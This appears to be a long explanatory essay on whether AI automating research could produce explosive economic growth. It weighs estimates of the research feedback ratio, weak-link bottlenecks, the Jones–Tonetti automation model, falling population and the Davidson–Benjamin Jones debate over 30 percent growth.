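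Other researchers have used different fields and methods. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) bases its estimate on computer vision, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used computer chess. The table gives the figures as Tadepalli reports them.

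| Field | Source | Estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the cost of running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Most central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges extend both above and below it. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random within plausible limits, the ratio was above 1 in 56 percent of cases. In 49 percent of cases, AI also took over new research tasks fast enough for progress to accelerate. He does not treat either figure as a probability, because the limits are judgements.

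The biggest disagreement is over how fast software improves. Tadepalli's baseline pools four estimates. At one extreme, the fall in the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance, after allowing for better hardware, implies that software improves 3.2-fold a year. Dividing that growth rate by the growth rate of staff gives a ratio of about 1.4. At the other extreme, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of AI model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except about 2.6-fold came from changes that work better the more computing power a developer uses. Counting only the 2.6-fold gain gives a ratio of about 0.1.

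The software loop assumes a fixed stock of chips, so if past software gains depended on ever larger computers, researchers whose computers stopped growing would not repeat those gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the same concern and adds that much software progress may come from better training data. (It also calls some earlier analyses of the loop overly conservative.) Chan and colleagues agree that the growth of computing power probably biases the estimates upward.

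Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who publish papers in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, so they may understate progress. Tadepalli's growth rates cover different periods. He measures staff largely from late 2022 but the running cost of models from April 2024. He calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress would accelerate, while knowing everything else would remove only 24 percent.

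The ratio for AI software is probably well above the one third that fits the whole economy, but it could easily be above or below 1.

### How fast would it go?

A ratio slightly above 1 would not produce much of an explosion. With a ratio of 1.07 and λ at 1, each doubling of software quality would take about 96 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that training efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. Starting from that rate, the pace of progress would take seven and a half years to rise tenfold, and software would by then have to be about two million billion times as efficient as at the start. Software would almost certainly reach some limit to its efficiency first, and the ratio has to fall below 1 as software approaches that limit.

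Higher estimates imply much faster acceleration. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling would then take 76 percent as long as the last, and the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is nearly twice the 3/4 that Jones chose for human researchers. If λ were 3/4 and the ratio were the same, the tenfold rise would take about 30 months. So how fast progress accelerates depends on λ as well as the ratio.

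These calculations start from today's pace of progress and leave out any sudden, possibly large, jump in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens per task, with up to eight hours allowed for each. At that rate, if AI systems were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Allowing for error, Chan and colleagues put the number between 2 million and 200 million.

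So many extra researchers would speed up progress for a while even if the ratio were below 1, but the speed-up would then fade, as it does when a government moves more people into research. Davidson and Houlden considered the initial speed-up, the ratio and the distance to the limits. They guess there is about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

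All of this describes a future in which AI does all AI research. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation are still below the level at which progress would accelerate on its own, though newer systems are probably getting close. They rely on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in July (METR 2026).

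The simple condition ignores that researchers also need chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* how this changes the threshold. If more thinking can easily replace experiments, λ/β still has to exceed 1. In an intermediate case where experiments and thinking count equally, only half of research effort grows with better software, so the ratio has to exceed 2. If experiments are hard to replace, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu point out that if ideas did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion.

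### Loops that strengthen each other

AI software is only one field of research, and improving it does not by itself raise output. Better software affects the wider economy through what AI researchers discover in other fields, from chips to medicines. Those discoveries can in turn help AI research.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research sectors as a network and identify two ways for automation to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress in one sector can make research in others more productive, and higher output can pay for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if the two effects together are strong enough, even if neither is strong enough alone.

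A simplified example shows why. Let the number of AI researchers be the product of three things: the quality of software, the quality of chips, and the amount of capital that society spends on chips. Suppose a 1 percent increase in AI researchers eventually improves software by s percent and chips by h percent, and raises the capital available through general economic growth by k percent. The number of researchers then rises by a further s + h + k percent, so growth accelerates if

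s + h + k > 1

Here k is the loop strength from before, which is 1/3 in an economy where people still do most of the work of making goods. If s is 0.83, the estimate for chess, software improvement alone would fade out. With the extra capital, s + k is 1.16, and growth accelerates even if chips never improve.

Chips may add far more than that. Bloom and colleagues' figures for transistor density imply a β of 0.2, so h would be 5 if λ were 1 and twice the density supported twice as many AI researchers. That would be enough without progress in software. Chips have not already set off an explosion, because people designed them and a denser chip did not produce more engineers.

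However, an h of 5 is too high for a forecast. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom's figures measure all research spending, including equipment, while AI would replace only the labour. Each further gain in density may also cost more as transistors approach physical limits. But h would still matter unless it were much smaller than 5.

Chan and colleagues cite another result from the network model, that tasks AI cannot yet do need not prevent an explosion if the automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks those would be or how much they would slow research.

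The sum also leaves out how long new technology takes to come into use. New software can be in use within days, while a new generation of chips needs years of manufacturing and construction. An economy could therefore meet the condition because of its chip research and still accelerate slowly for a decade.

### How long is a generation?

The history of the feedback loop between population and ideas is some reason to take the AI loop seriously. It is much less useful for predicting how large the AI loop's effect would be, because λ and β for AI research have to be estimated from data on AI research.

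The number of AI researchers could grow faster than the number of human ones, because a company that has trained one AI system can immediately run thousands of copies, while each person takes about twenty years to raise. Improvements in AI software also pass to every later copy, so quality can accumulate, whereas each human generation has to start its schooling again. And richer parents chose to have fewer children, but a company with more money has no similar reason to buy fewer chips.

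The loop still takes time, because people or AI systems have to design, train and test each new model. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the usual equations leave out this delay by treating feedback as continuous, as if each tiny improvement went straight back into research. Ord calls the time for one round of the loop its generation time, and proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if that time shrinks quickly towards zero.

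If each round takes at least a day, for example, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite however large the improvements are. The percentage growth rate can still keep rising for ever, but the curve never becomes vertical.

An old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff illustrates the difference. Suppose computers double in speed after two years and then do the research for the next doubling themselves, at twice the pace. The following doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the acceleration stops at the fourth doubling and speed never becomes infinite, but it still rises 16-fold a year from then on.

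Ord thinks a path like this is plausible. Progress would speed up as AI shortened the generation time, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate once that time could fall no further, and level off as AI approached some upper limit. The main training of a leading model can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Three months is about a hundredth of a human generation. Developers can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, so some rounds of improvement are much shorter.

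Ord's argument also applies to people. Kremer's basic model and von Foerster's curve both reach infinity because they let population respond with no minimum delay. By his reasoning, the original loop could never have reached infinity, even with no limit on family size.

Ord's result corrects the mathematics but does little to reduce the practical stakes. If AI research became ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, even if research never accelerated again. The result also means that a few years of data cannot prove that growth is heading for infinity. If AI ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, its growth would be accelerating, but if that pattern continued, ability would still be finite at every future date.

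### A million copies of one researcher

AI researchers may duplicate each other's work more than people do, because copies of the same model have the same training and may try the same approaches to a problem. A million copies could then find far fewer ideas than a million different people, which would mean a low λ in the idea production function.

The effect could decide whether the loop accelerates. If λ for AI copies were half as large as for the human teams behind Tadepalli's estimate, the ratio of 1.07 would fall to about 0.53, and a software explosion would fade out. In the loop through capital, λ/β would fall from 1/3 to 1/6, and α would have to reach 0.89 before growth accelerated without limit, even if machines did all the research.

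Existing estimates cannot settle how many ideas AI researchers would produce, because they come from periods when people did the research. Developers might reduce duplication by giving copies of an AI model different instructions, training or parts of a problem. Copies might also coordinate better than people do, since they can pass on results quickly and in full. But we should not expect equal numbers of AI and human researchers to produce the same number of ideas.

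Some experiments make sense only after others have finished, so even with perfect coordination, adding researchers eventually stops shortening a project. In the usual equation, enough extra researchers can produce any rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a model that adds a limit on how much research can happen at the same time. In that model, a ratio above 1 is not enough to show that progress would explode. The limit matters more for AI than it has for people, because no country has been able to put 20 million researchers to work on one problem.

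## What could hold growth back even if AI does the research?

In many kinds of production, machines' output can't make up for a shortage of human work, although the conditions for accelerating growth assumed it could. A hospital that can read unlimited X-rays still needs someone to set broken bones. Economists call such a task a weak link, meaning it is essential and limits total output no matter how much the other tasks produce.

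Kremer, whose population model explained the original acceleration, also wrote the standard theory of weak links in 1993. He called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) uses the theory to argue that economic growth depends less on the pace of AI than on whatever AI cannot speed up.

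### Two tasks and a ceiling

Suppose a housing firm has two essential tasks, drawing plans and building, and spends half its money on each. Measure each task so that it starts at 100, and let

output = 2 / (1/plans + 1/building)

Output also starts at 100. If AI produces ten times as many plans, output rises to 182. With a hundred times as many it rises to 198, and with unlimited plans it stops at 200. At that point only building limits output, so doubling the amount of building would double output.

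The height of the ceiling depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between tasks when relative prices change. If plans become 1 percent cheaper relative to building, buyers use about ε percent more plans relative to building. In the formula above, ε is 1/2. When ε is below one, the quantity bought rises by a smaller percentage than the price falls, so the cheaper task takes a shrinking share of spending, and even an unlimited supply of it leaves output finite. There is no ceiling if ε is one or more.

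The history of computers is consistent with ε below one. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US private business income that goes to owners of computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Their paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, sets ε at 0.3. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for ε, because firms also replace labour by automating whole tasks.

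### What unlimited software would buy

In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones asks what would happen if the economy had infinite software. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, and his answer is that we would be about 2 percent richer. The general formula is

output multiplies by (1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε))

where s is the share of spending on the tasks that become free. The 2 percent figure assumes an ε of 1/2. With an ε of 0.3, the gain is only 0.9 percent.

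The formula doesn't account for the other work the programmers could do. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, make a similar calculation but let the freed workers and machines spread evenly over the remaining tasks. The table shows the results of both methods with ε = 0.3.

| What becomes free | Share of spending | Rise in output if nothing moves | Rise in output if freed resources move |
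|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 78% |
| Nine tenths of all tasks | 90% | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| All but a hundredth | 99% | 7-fold | 720-fold |

The difference is small for software but very large for nearly complete automation. The truth lies somewhere between the last two columns, since an accountant can retrain as an electrician, but doing so takes time. Jones and Tonetti's full model lets workers move between jobs, so their well-known small numbers for software and cognitive work are more pessimistic than that model implies.

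All of these are level effects, but a large one can look like explosive growth while it is happening. A 27-fold rise would average more than 30 percent a year if it took 12 years, but less than 7 percent if it took 50.

### How much growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti studied how weak links shaped past growth. In their model, production requires a fixed list of tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. A firm uses machines for a task once they become cheaper than people.

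Automating a task saves almost nothing at first. The gains come later, because machines improve faster than people. Suppose a farm pays workers $100 to harvest a field, and the cost of using a machine has been falling by 3.6 percent a year. The farm buys the machine when its cost reaches $100, so it saves nothing that day. Ten years later, the machine harvests the field for $69.

To measure this, they needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry, it listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and estimated how far firms had automated each one in different years. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks across US private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. That means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

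Jones and Tonetti also had to assume that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

With those ingredients they could divide up TFP growth (in standard units):

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

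For private business since 1950 the numbers are roughly

1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

The baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and every other source of TFP growth, is about zero. It leaves out education because the official statistics already exclude it. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

They then calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 percent of later TFP growth would have disappeared. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that hardly any spending went to them, and the tasks still done by people would have held back growth.

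This does not compete with research as an explanation of growth. Research makes machines better, and automation determines how much of the economy benefits.

I would not lean on the 87 percent, though, if the "I" were a government planning around it.

The figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and freezing automation might have reduced annual growth by as little as 0.04 points. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to see how consistent the answers are. The choice of ε matters less, since lowering it to 0.1 still leaves a loss of at least 57 percent. The headline figure has also changed between drafts. Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a February talk in which automation accounted for around half of past growth.

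### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti assumed that research drives the improvement of machines and that automation speeds up research as well as production. They set β at 3 and λ at 1, close to the estimates for the whole economy, and ran the model twice, first with AI continuing the past pattern of private business and then with the whole economy behaving as the computer industry has.

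| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people (points a year) | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Growth of income per person at the start (% a year) | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Later growth (% a year) | 2.5 by 2075 | 9.6 by 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback loop | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Infinite income | not this century | around 2060 |

Growth accelerates in both runs, but slowly in the first. After 40 years of acceleration, income in that run is only about 13 percent above its old trend in 2060. The loop strength of 0.95 is just below the threshold of 1, and with population growing by 1 percent a year it implies long-run growth of 19 percent. The economy would not reach that rate in the lifetime of anyone alive today. The rate is also very sensitive to loop strength, and would fall to 9 percent at a strength of 0.90.

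Income becomes infinite in the second run only if machines can eventually do everything. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth rises sharply and then falls towards the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. In the first run, these two outcomes would be indistinguishable for about 75 years.

The simulation behind the 2060 date starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, about twice the rate the United States has actually had. If growth rises above its past rate later than 2020, the explosion also comes later. Jones's slides from May contain a faster version of this run, with growth of 13 percent by 2040, while the slow run barely changed.

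*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but not necessarily the harms. Production needs every link in the chain to work, whereas someone using AI to attack the financial system needs to break only one.

### Will the last human tasks go slowly?

Most of the argument about weak links is about how fast machines will take over the tasks people still do. By ChatGPT's estimates, people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If machines keep taking over 1.7 percent of what remains each year, people's share will fall to 1 percent about 170 years later. At 4.2 percent a year, the rate in the computer industry, that would take 70 years, and at 20 percent a year it would take 15.

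The blog Bayesian Investor expects it to jump. Past machines each did one job, so every task needed its own invention, but an AI system that learns generally can apply what it learns on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this. The blog expects robots to match a typical worker at general labour around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The remaining weak links would be things like energy rather than human labour, so ε for human tasks would stop mattering.

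The conclusion there depends mostly on the robot forecast, and progress on office work is only indirect evidence for that forecast. Jones points out that self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005 and are still spreading more than 20 years later. The tasks people still do are also the ones that a century of attempts has failed to automate.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes the model itself. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks together, whereas firms would invest heavily in whichever task was holding them back. It has no separate stock of AI ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than the rest of the economy improves. It has no digital workers either, whose number could grow with investment. Coey also doubts that λ and β would stay the same once AI helps scientists combine earlier work and choose their experiments.

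These are fair criticisms, and the model could be extended fairly directly to address all but the last. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. The network model of research sectors addresses some of the criticisms, but its outcome also depends on how fast automation advances, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes. Neither model can predict that speed from theory.

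### Chips, experiments and the physical world

Benjamin Jones, who wrote about the burden of knowledge, argued in 2025 that the steps in research that are hard to improve will limit how much research gains from AI's help with the other steps.

For AI research, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four inputs that could run short: human labour, chips for experiments, chips for training, and data. Human labour would run short if AI could do only some of the work, because a growing number of AI researchers would have to wait for a fixed number of people to do the rest. The uses of chips also compete, since a chip that is running an AI researcher cannot test that researcher's idea at the same time.

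Tadepalli describes two ways progress could stall. If AI systems become more capable but need just as much computing power to run, a fixed stock of chips supports a fixed number of them, and a fixed population of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth. If they need less computing power but become no more capable, their number keeps growing, but people still have to do the tasks that AI can't and so become the limit. AI research therefore has to keep improving both the capability of these systems and their efficiency.

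Outside computing, more thinking often can't shorten an experiment. Suppose a new drug needs four years of design and six years of trials. If AI made design instant, each drug would take six years instead of ten. Companies could test many more drugs at once, so the number of new drugs might rise by much more than this time saving suggests, but only if they can find enough patients, clinics and money. Mathematics and software face few such limits, so AI research will probably move fastest there. As in the 2 percent example, many new ideas in a small part of the economy add little to total output.

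Machines also need data from the physical world to learn physical work. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, models an economy in which data drive automation. Under a condition on how quickly extra data lose their value, machines do everything in the limit, even when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. The result doesn't specify how long this would take, and it could take decades.

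People may also have to check AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls verification the ultimate weak link, and argues that even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the remaining 1 percent, human oversight, will prevent runaway growth. It may well be right that growth can't be infinite, but the earlier table shows that output could still rise sevenfold if nobody changes jobs, and far more if many of the people AI displaces become checkers.

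### Land, energy and the cost of an AI worker

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth. They judged most of them unlikely to block it, but warned that several depend on the same unknown, ε, so those could easily turn out right or wrong together.

Land and energy must limit growth eventually. One estimate is that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that buildings and roads cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land. Output could therefore grow roughly a hundredfold even if land and energy were never used more efficiently. At 30 percent a year, that would take about 18 years. So these limits allow explosive growth, but not for long, and a shortage of something more specific could slow it sooner.

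Factories and power stations also take time to build. China sustained growth of around 10 percent a year while catching up, with occasional years near 15, but explosive growth would need about 30. China was also copying equipment that already existed, which made growth easier than it would be for an economy that had to develop new equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help with the building.

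Cost could also limit growth. A 2023 estimate put the hardware and electricity for one human-equivalent AI worker at about $15,000, assuming AI software as efficient as the brain. At that price, an economy investing a fifth of its output could grow by 30 percent a year just by adding AI workers, without any new ideas. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, and at ten times the cost the economy would not grow that fast. The calculation also leaves out robots.

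### Rules and slow adoption

Governments could create weak links by law, for example by requiring a human doctor to approve each treatment. They could also restrict the training of large models or the data that developers may use. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold worldwide for decades, because the money and military power at stake would tempt countries to abandon them. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which treaties have slowed but not stopped. They also note that Britain banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers still carried the technology abroad.

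The British example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from crossing borders. It is less informative about rules on using a technology within a country, which a hospital or a court can hardly evade. Such rules seem more likely to slow growth in particular services than to prevent it everywhere.

Even without rules, firms take time to change. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, cites Paul David's research on factories' switch to electricity, which was not complete until the 1940s, some 60 years after Edison's first power stations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* makes the same point about earlier technologies, which appeared in economic data only after businesses had reorganised around them. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describes some researchers who expect AI to need more than ten years to do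 many work tasks reliably, because of brittle systems, unusual cases and friction inside organisations.

The price of AI is becoming less of an obstacle. It has fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to a study whose abstract appears in Taylor's *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (2026). The cost of adapting AI to a particular firm may matter more. *AI and Scale* (2026) models computer vision, where each firm has to pay to train a system for its own tasks before it saves anything, so big firms adopt it first. The paper projects that 23 percent of US firms will use the technology by 2035, but that those firms will employ 60 percent of workers.

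Slow adoption of AI delays income growth more than it delays new ideas. A few AI companies can automate their own research before most others adopt AI. But output won't rise much until people in other fields, such as dentists and builders, use it too, and the loop through capital depends on that extra output to pay for more machines.

### When people want people

People may keep doing some jobs because customers prefer a human. Jones and Tonetti mention kindergarten teaching, professional sport and comforting a patient with dementia. A robot that could outrun any footballer might still not attract spectators.

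Such tastes can greatly slow measured growth, because GDP weights each activity by its share of spending. Suppose the output of machine-made goods grows by 50 percent a year and the output of human services stays the same. If people spend half their income on each, the economy grows by 25 percent. As machine-made goods get cheaper, spending shifts towards human services. Once human services take 90 percent of spending, the economy grows by only 5 percent, even though the output of machine-made goods still grows by 50 percent.

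Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection often underrates how well a truly general AI could replace people. They may be right about tax advice, but a better machine does not help when people want a service because a human provides it. No one knows how much of their income people would spend on such services in a far richer world.

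## What growth do forecasters expect, and what has happened so far?

If people go on doing nearly all the research, growth in rich countries will probably be slower than it has been. Semi-endogenous theory gives the lowest figure. Schooling, research intensity and the share of people with jobs all have ceilings, so in the end income per person grows at γ times the growth rate of population, n. With the values that Charles Jones used to account for past growth,

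γ · n = 1/3 × 1 percent ≈ 0.3 percent a year

At 2 percent a year, incomes double in 35 years. At 0.3 percent, they take more than two centuries.

A figure of 1 percent for population growth already looks too high. The world's population is growing by 0.83 percent a year, and the United Nations projected in 2024 that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly fall. From today's 8.3 billion, that means average growth of less than 0.4 percent a year until the peak, and a third of that is little more than 0.1 percent.

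These rates apply to the distant future, not the 2030s, because research intensity could keep rising for a century. But rising education used to add half a percentage point a year to growth, and most of that contribution has already disappeared.

### If the number of researchers shrinks

The formula γ · n fails when population falls. It gives a negative growth rate, but a slightly smaller population would still know how to make antibiotics. In 2020, Jones worked out what happens to growth when population falls. He called the result the "Empty Planet", after a book on falling birth rates by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

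Suppose the number of researchers falls by a constant percentage, η (eta), every year. The idea production function becomes

growth of A = R₀^λ · e^(−ληt) · A^(−β)

where R₀ is the number of researchers today and t is the number of years from now. There are fewer researchers each year, and each one finds it harder to make progress. Adding up all future growth gives a finite stock of ideas:

final A / today's A = (1 + β·g₀/(λη))^(1/β)

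where g₀ is the growth rate of ideas today, which Jones puts at 1 percent a year. If β is zero, as in Romer's model, the ratio is e^(g₀/(λη)) instead. The table sets λ at 1.

| Fall in number of researchers (% a year) | Final income if β is 3 | Final income if β is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.4 times today's | 55 times today's |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 7.4 times |
| 1 | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |

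Income levels off because the total amount of future research is finite. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, all future research adds up to 100 years of work at today's level. With β at 3, that work raises income by 59 percent, a gain that used to take the United States about 23 years. Income also levels off in Romer's model, although the final level can be much higher.

Jones points out that a family would hardly notice the difference between an average of 2.2 children and one of 1.9. In the theory, incomes rise forever if the average is 2.2, but stagnate as the population vanishes if it is 1.9. In the figures he used, women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average in 2015–2020. The UN's 2024 estimate for the world was 2.3, slightly above the 2.1 or so that keeps a population steady.

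The mathematics is sound, but it describes a very distant future. Income levels off only if the number of *researchers* shrinks, which need not happen until long after population peaks. If population fell by 0.5 percent a year while research intensity rose by 2 percent, research effort would still grow by 1.5 percent a year. Birth rates could also recover during the centuries it would take for income to level off.

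### Talent that never reached a laboratory

Jones's main reason for optimism, apart from AI, is that most of the world's people have never had much chance to become researchers. The United States, Western Europe and Japan have about 1 billion people between them, and China and India each have at least that many. He can imagine the number of researchers rising three- to sevenfold as the rest of the world develops. With γ at one third, this would eventually multiply income by

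3^(1/3) ≈ 1.44 or 7^(1/3) ≈ 1.91

If half of that gain arrives within a century, it adds 0.2 to 0.4 points a year to growth.

Women are the other large group. Jones cites an estimate by Jean-Felix Brouillette that removing the barriers to women becoming inventors could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth over the next century. He also cites work by Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, which found that children who come into contact with inventors are much more likely to become inventors themselves. Girls, children of some races and children from poor neighbourhoods have less of this contact, even when their maths scores are as good as other children's.

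Adding the top of each range to the 0.3 points from population gives about 1 percent a year, half the old rate. This estimate is high because part of the Chinese gain has already happened, as the counts of researchers show, and China's low birth rate will shrink its supply of young scientists. The gains in those ranges are also level effects, so they would eventually stop adding to growth.

### Why 150 steady years need not rule out acceleration

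Output per person at the frontier has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. People who expect AI to speed up growth have to explain why electricity, cars and computers did not.

Davidson answered in 2021 that falling birth rates had broken the population-ideas loop in the richest countries from about 1880, so the theory predicts steady growth after that. If output could buy AI workers, the loop would resume, and the centuries before 1880, when growth was accelerating, would be the better guide to future growth.

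Davidson considered a rival explanation, that growth stopped accelerating because ideas became much harder to find. In the models he studied, growth would have kept accelerating anyway if population had kept responding to output. But this result depends on the parameter values. With β at 3 and land's share at a third, growth in Kremer's model would not have accelerated at all. So the broken link between output and population is a good explanation for the years of steady growth, but it may not be the only one.

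The same theory made Davidson take stagnation seriously, because without AI the slowdown in population growth should slow everything else. He gave these probabilities for growth in world output per person before 2100:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30 percent a year for more than a decade | about 30% |
| Above 5 percent for more than two decades, but never explosive | about 8% |
| Between 1.5 and 5 percent | about 25% |
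| Below 1.5 percent | about 40% |

His figures add up to more than 100 percent because he rounded them. He warned that on another day he might have put the first figure at 15 percent or at 60.

Most of the first figure comes from multiplying two guesses. He put the chance that by 2080 AI could do any job a top human worker can do remotely at 45 percent, and the chance that growth would then become explosive at 60 percent. He made these guesses in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Raising the first guess to 90 percent today and keeping the second would give 54 percent.

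Davidson also tried to make Roodman's curve less prone to explosive growth. He measured how much the growth rate of gross world product had changed over each past 1.6-fold increase in output, then simulated futures by drawing at random from those changes, favouring recent ones. Half of the simulated futures reached explosive growth by 2093, compared with 2043 for Roodman's curve. The simulations still left out the fall in birth rates, so they are better as a test of the curve than as a forecast.

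### "Very unlikely"

Benjamin Jones, the economist behind the burden-of-knowledge theory, reviewed Davidson's report and liked it, but thought growth of 30 percent "very unlikely".

Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise has a precedent. Benjamin Jones objected that the ratio depends on a very uncertain starting point. If early growth was 0.03 percent, it rose a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300 percent growth plausible. He thought history showed only that growth can rise by about three percentage *points*. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used this argument to wrongly dismiss 3 percent growth. This is a good reason not to rule out 30 percent growth, but Davidson accepted that it is no reason to expect it.

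Growth of 30 percent a year is also hard to picture. Over 25 years it would make people about 700 times richer (Benjamin Jones rounded this up to 1,000), whereas the average American today has about 100 times the income needed to avoid starvation. Almost every machine and building would have to change. Pilots, airlines, doctors and public employees would try to stop changes that made their skills or property worthless, and governments already struggle with such conflicts when growth is ordinary. Davidson thought this resistance could cause long delays, but that one region allowing automation would be enough to end them, because others would copy it or fall far behind.

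The review's main objection was that weak links can hold back growth even when some tasks become much more productive. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Farming has become so productive that it now makes up about 2 percent of American output, down from around half. More self-driving cars would not get anyone across town faster, and they might make traffic worse.

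Benjamin Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by 50 percent, while Davidson calculated that it would quadruple. The gap comes from ε, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Davidson used 2/3, while a 50 percent rise implies about 0.37. With the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, income would rise by 35 percent. Quadrupling income could sustain 30 percent growth for about five years, while a 35 percent rise could sustain it for little more than one.

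Davidson then argued that world output per person would rise a hundredfold, without new kinds of goods, if everyone consumed as much as people who spend $1 million a year. Benjamin Jones replied that this is a different problem. Poor countries already fail to use existing technology, he said, often because of corruption, conflict or insecure property rights, and nobody had explained how AI would fix those.

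By the end their views were somewhat closer. Benjamin Jones still found sustained growth of 30 percent too extreme, but said it was more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade.

### Davidson's later estimates

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) is more specific than Davidson's earlier work about how growth might explode. It describes three stages: AI first directs human workers, then robots run factories without people, and finally very small machines build things almost atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar expect this process to start after the explosion in AI research and to go more slowly at first, but think the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks.

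*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from Forethought, where Davidson works, estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops would sustain acceleration in AI progress: about 50 percent for better software alone, about 65 percent for better chip technology, and about 80 percent for building more chips. National income could respond much less than AI progress.

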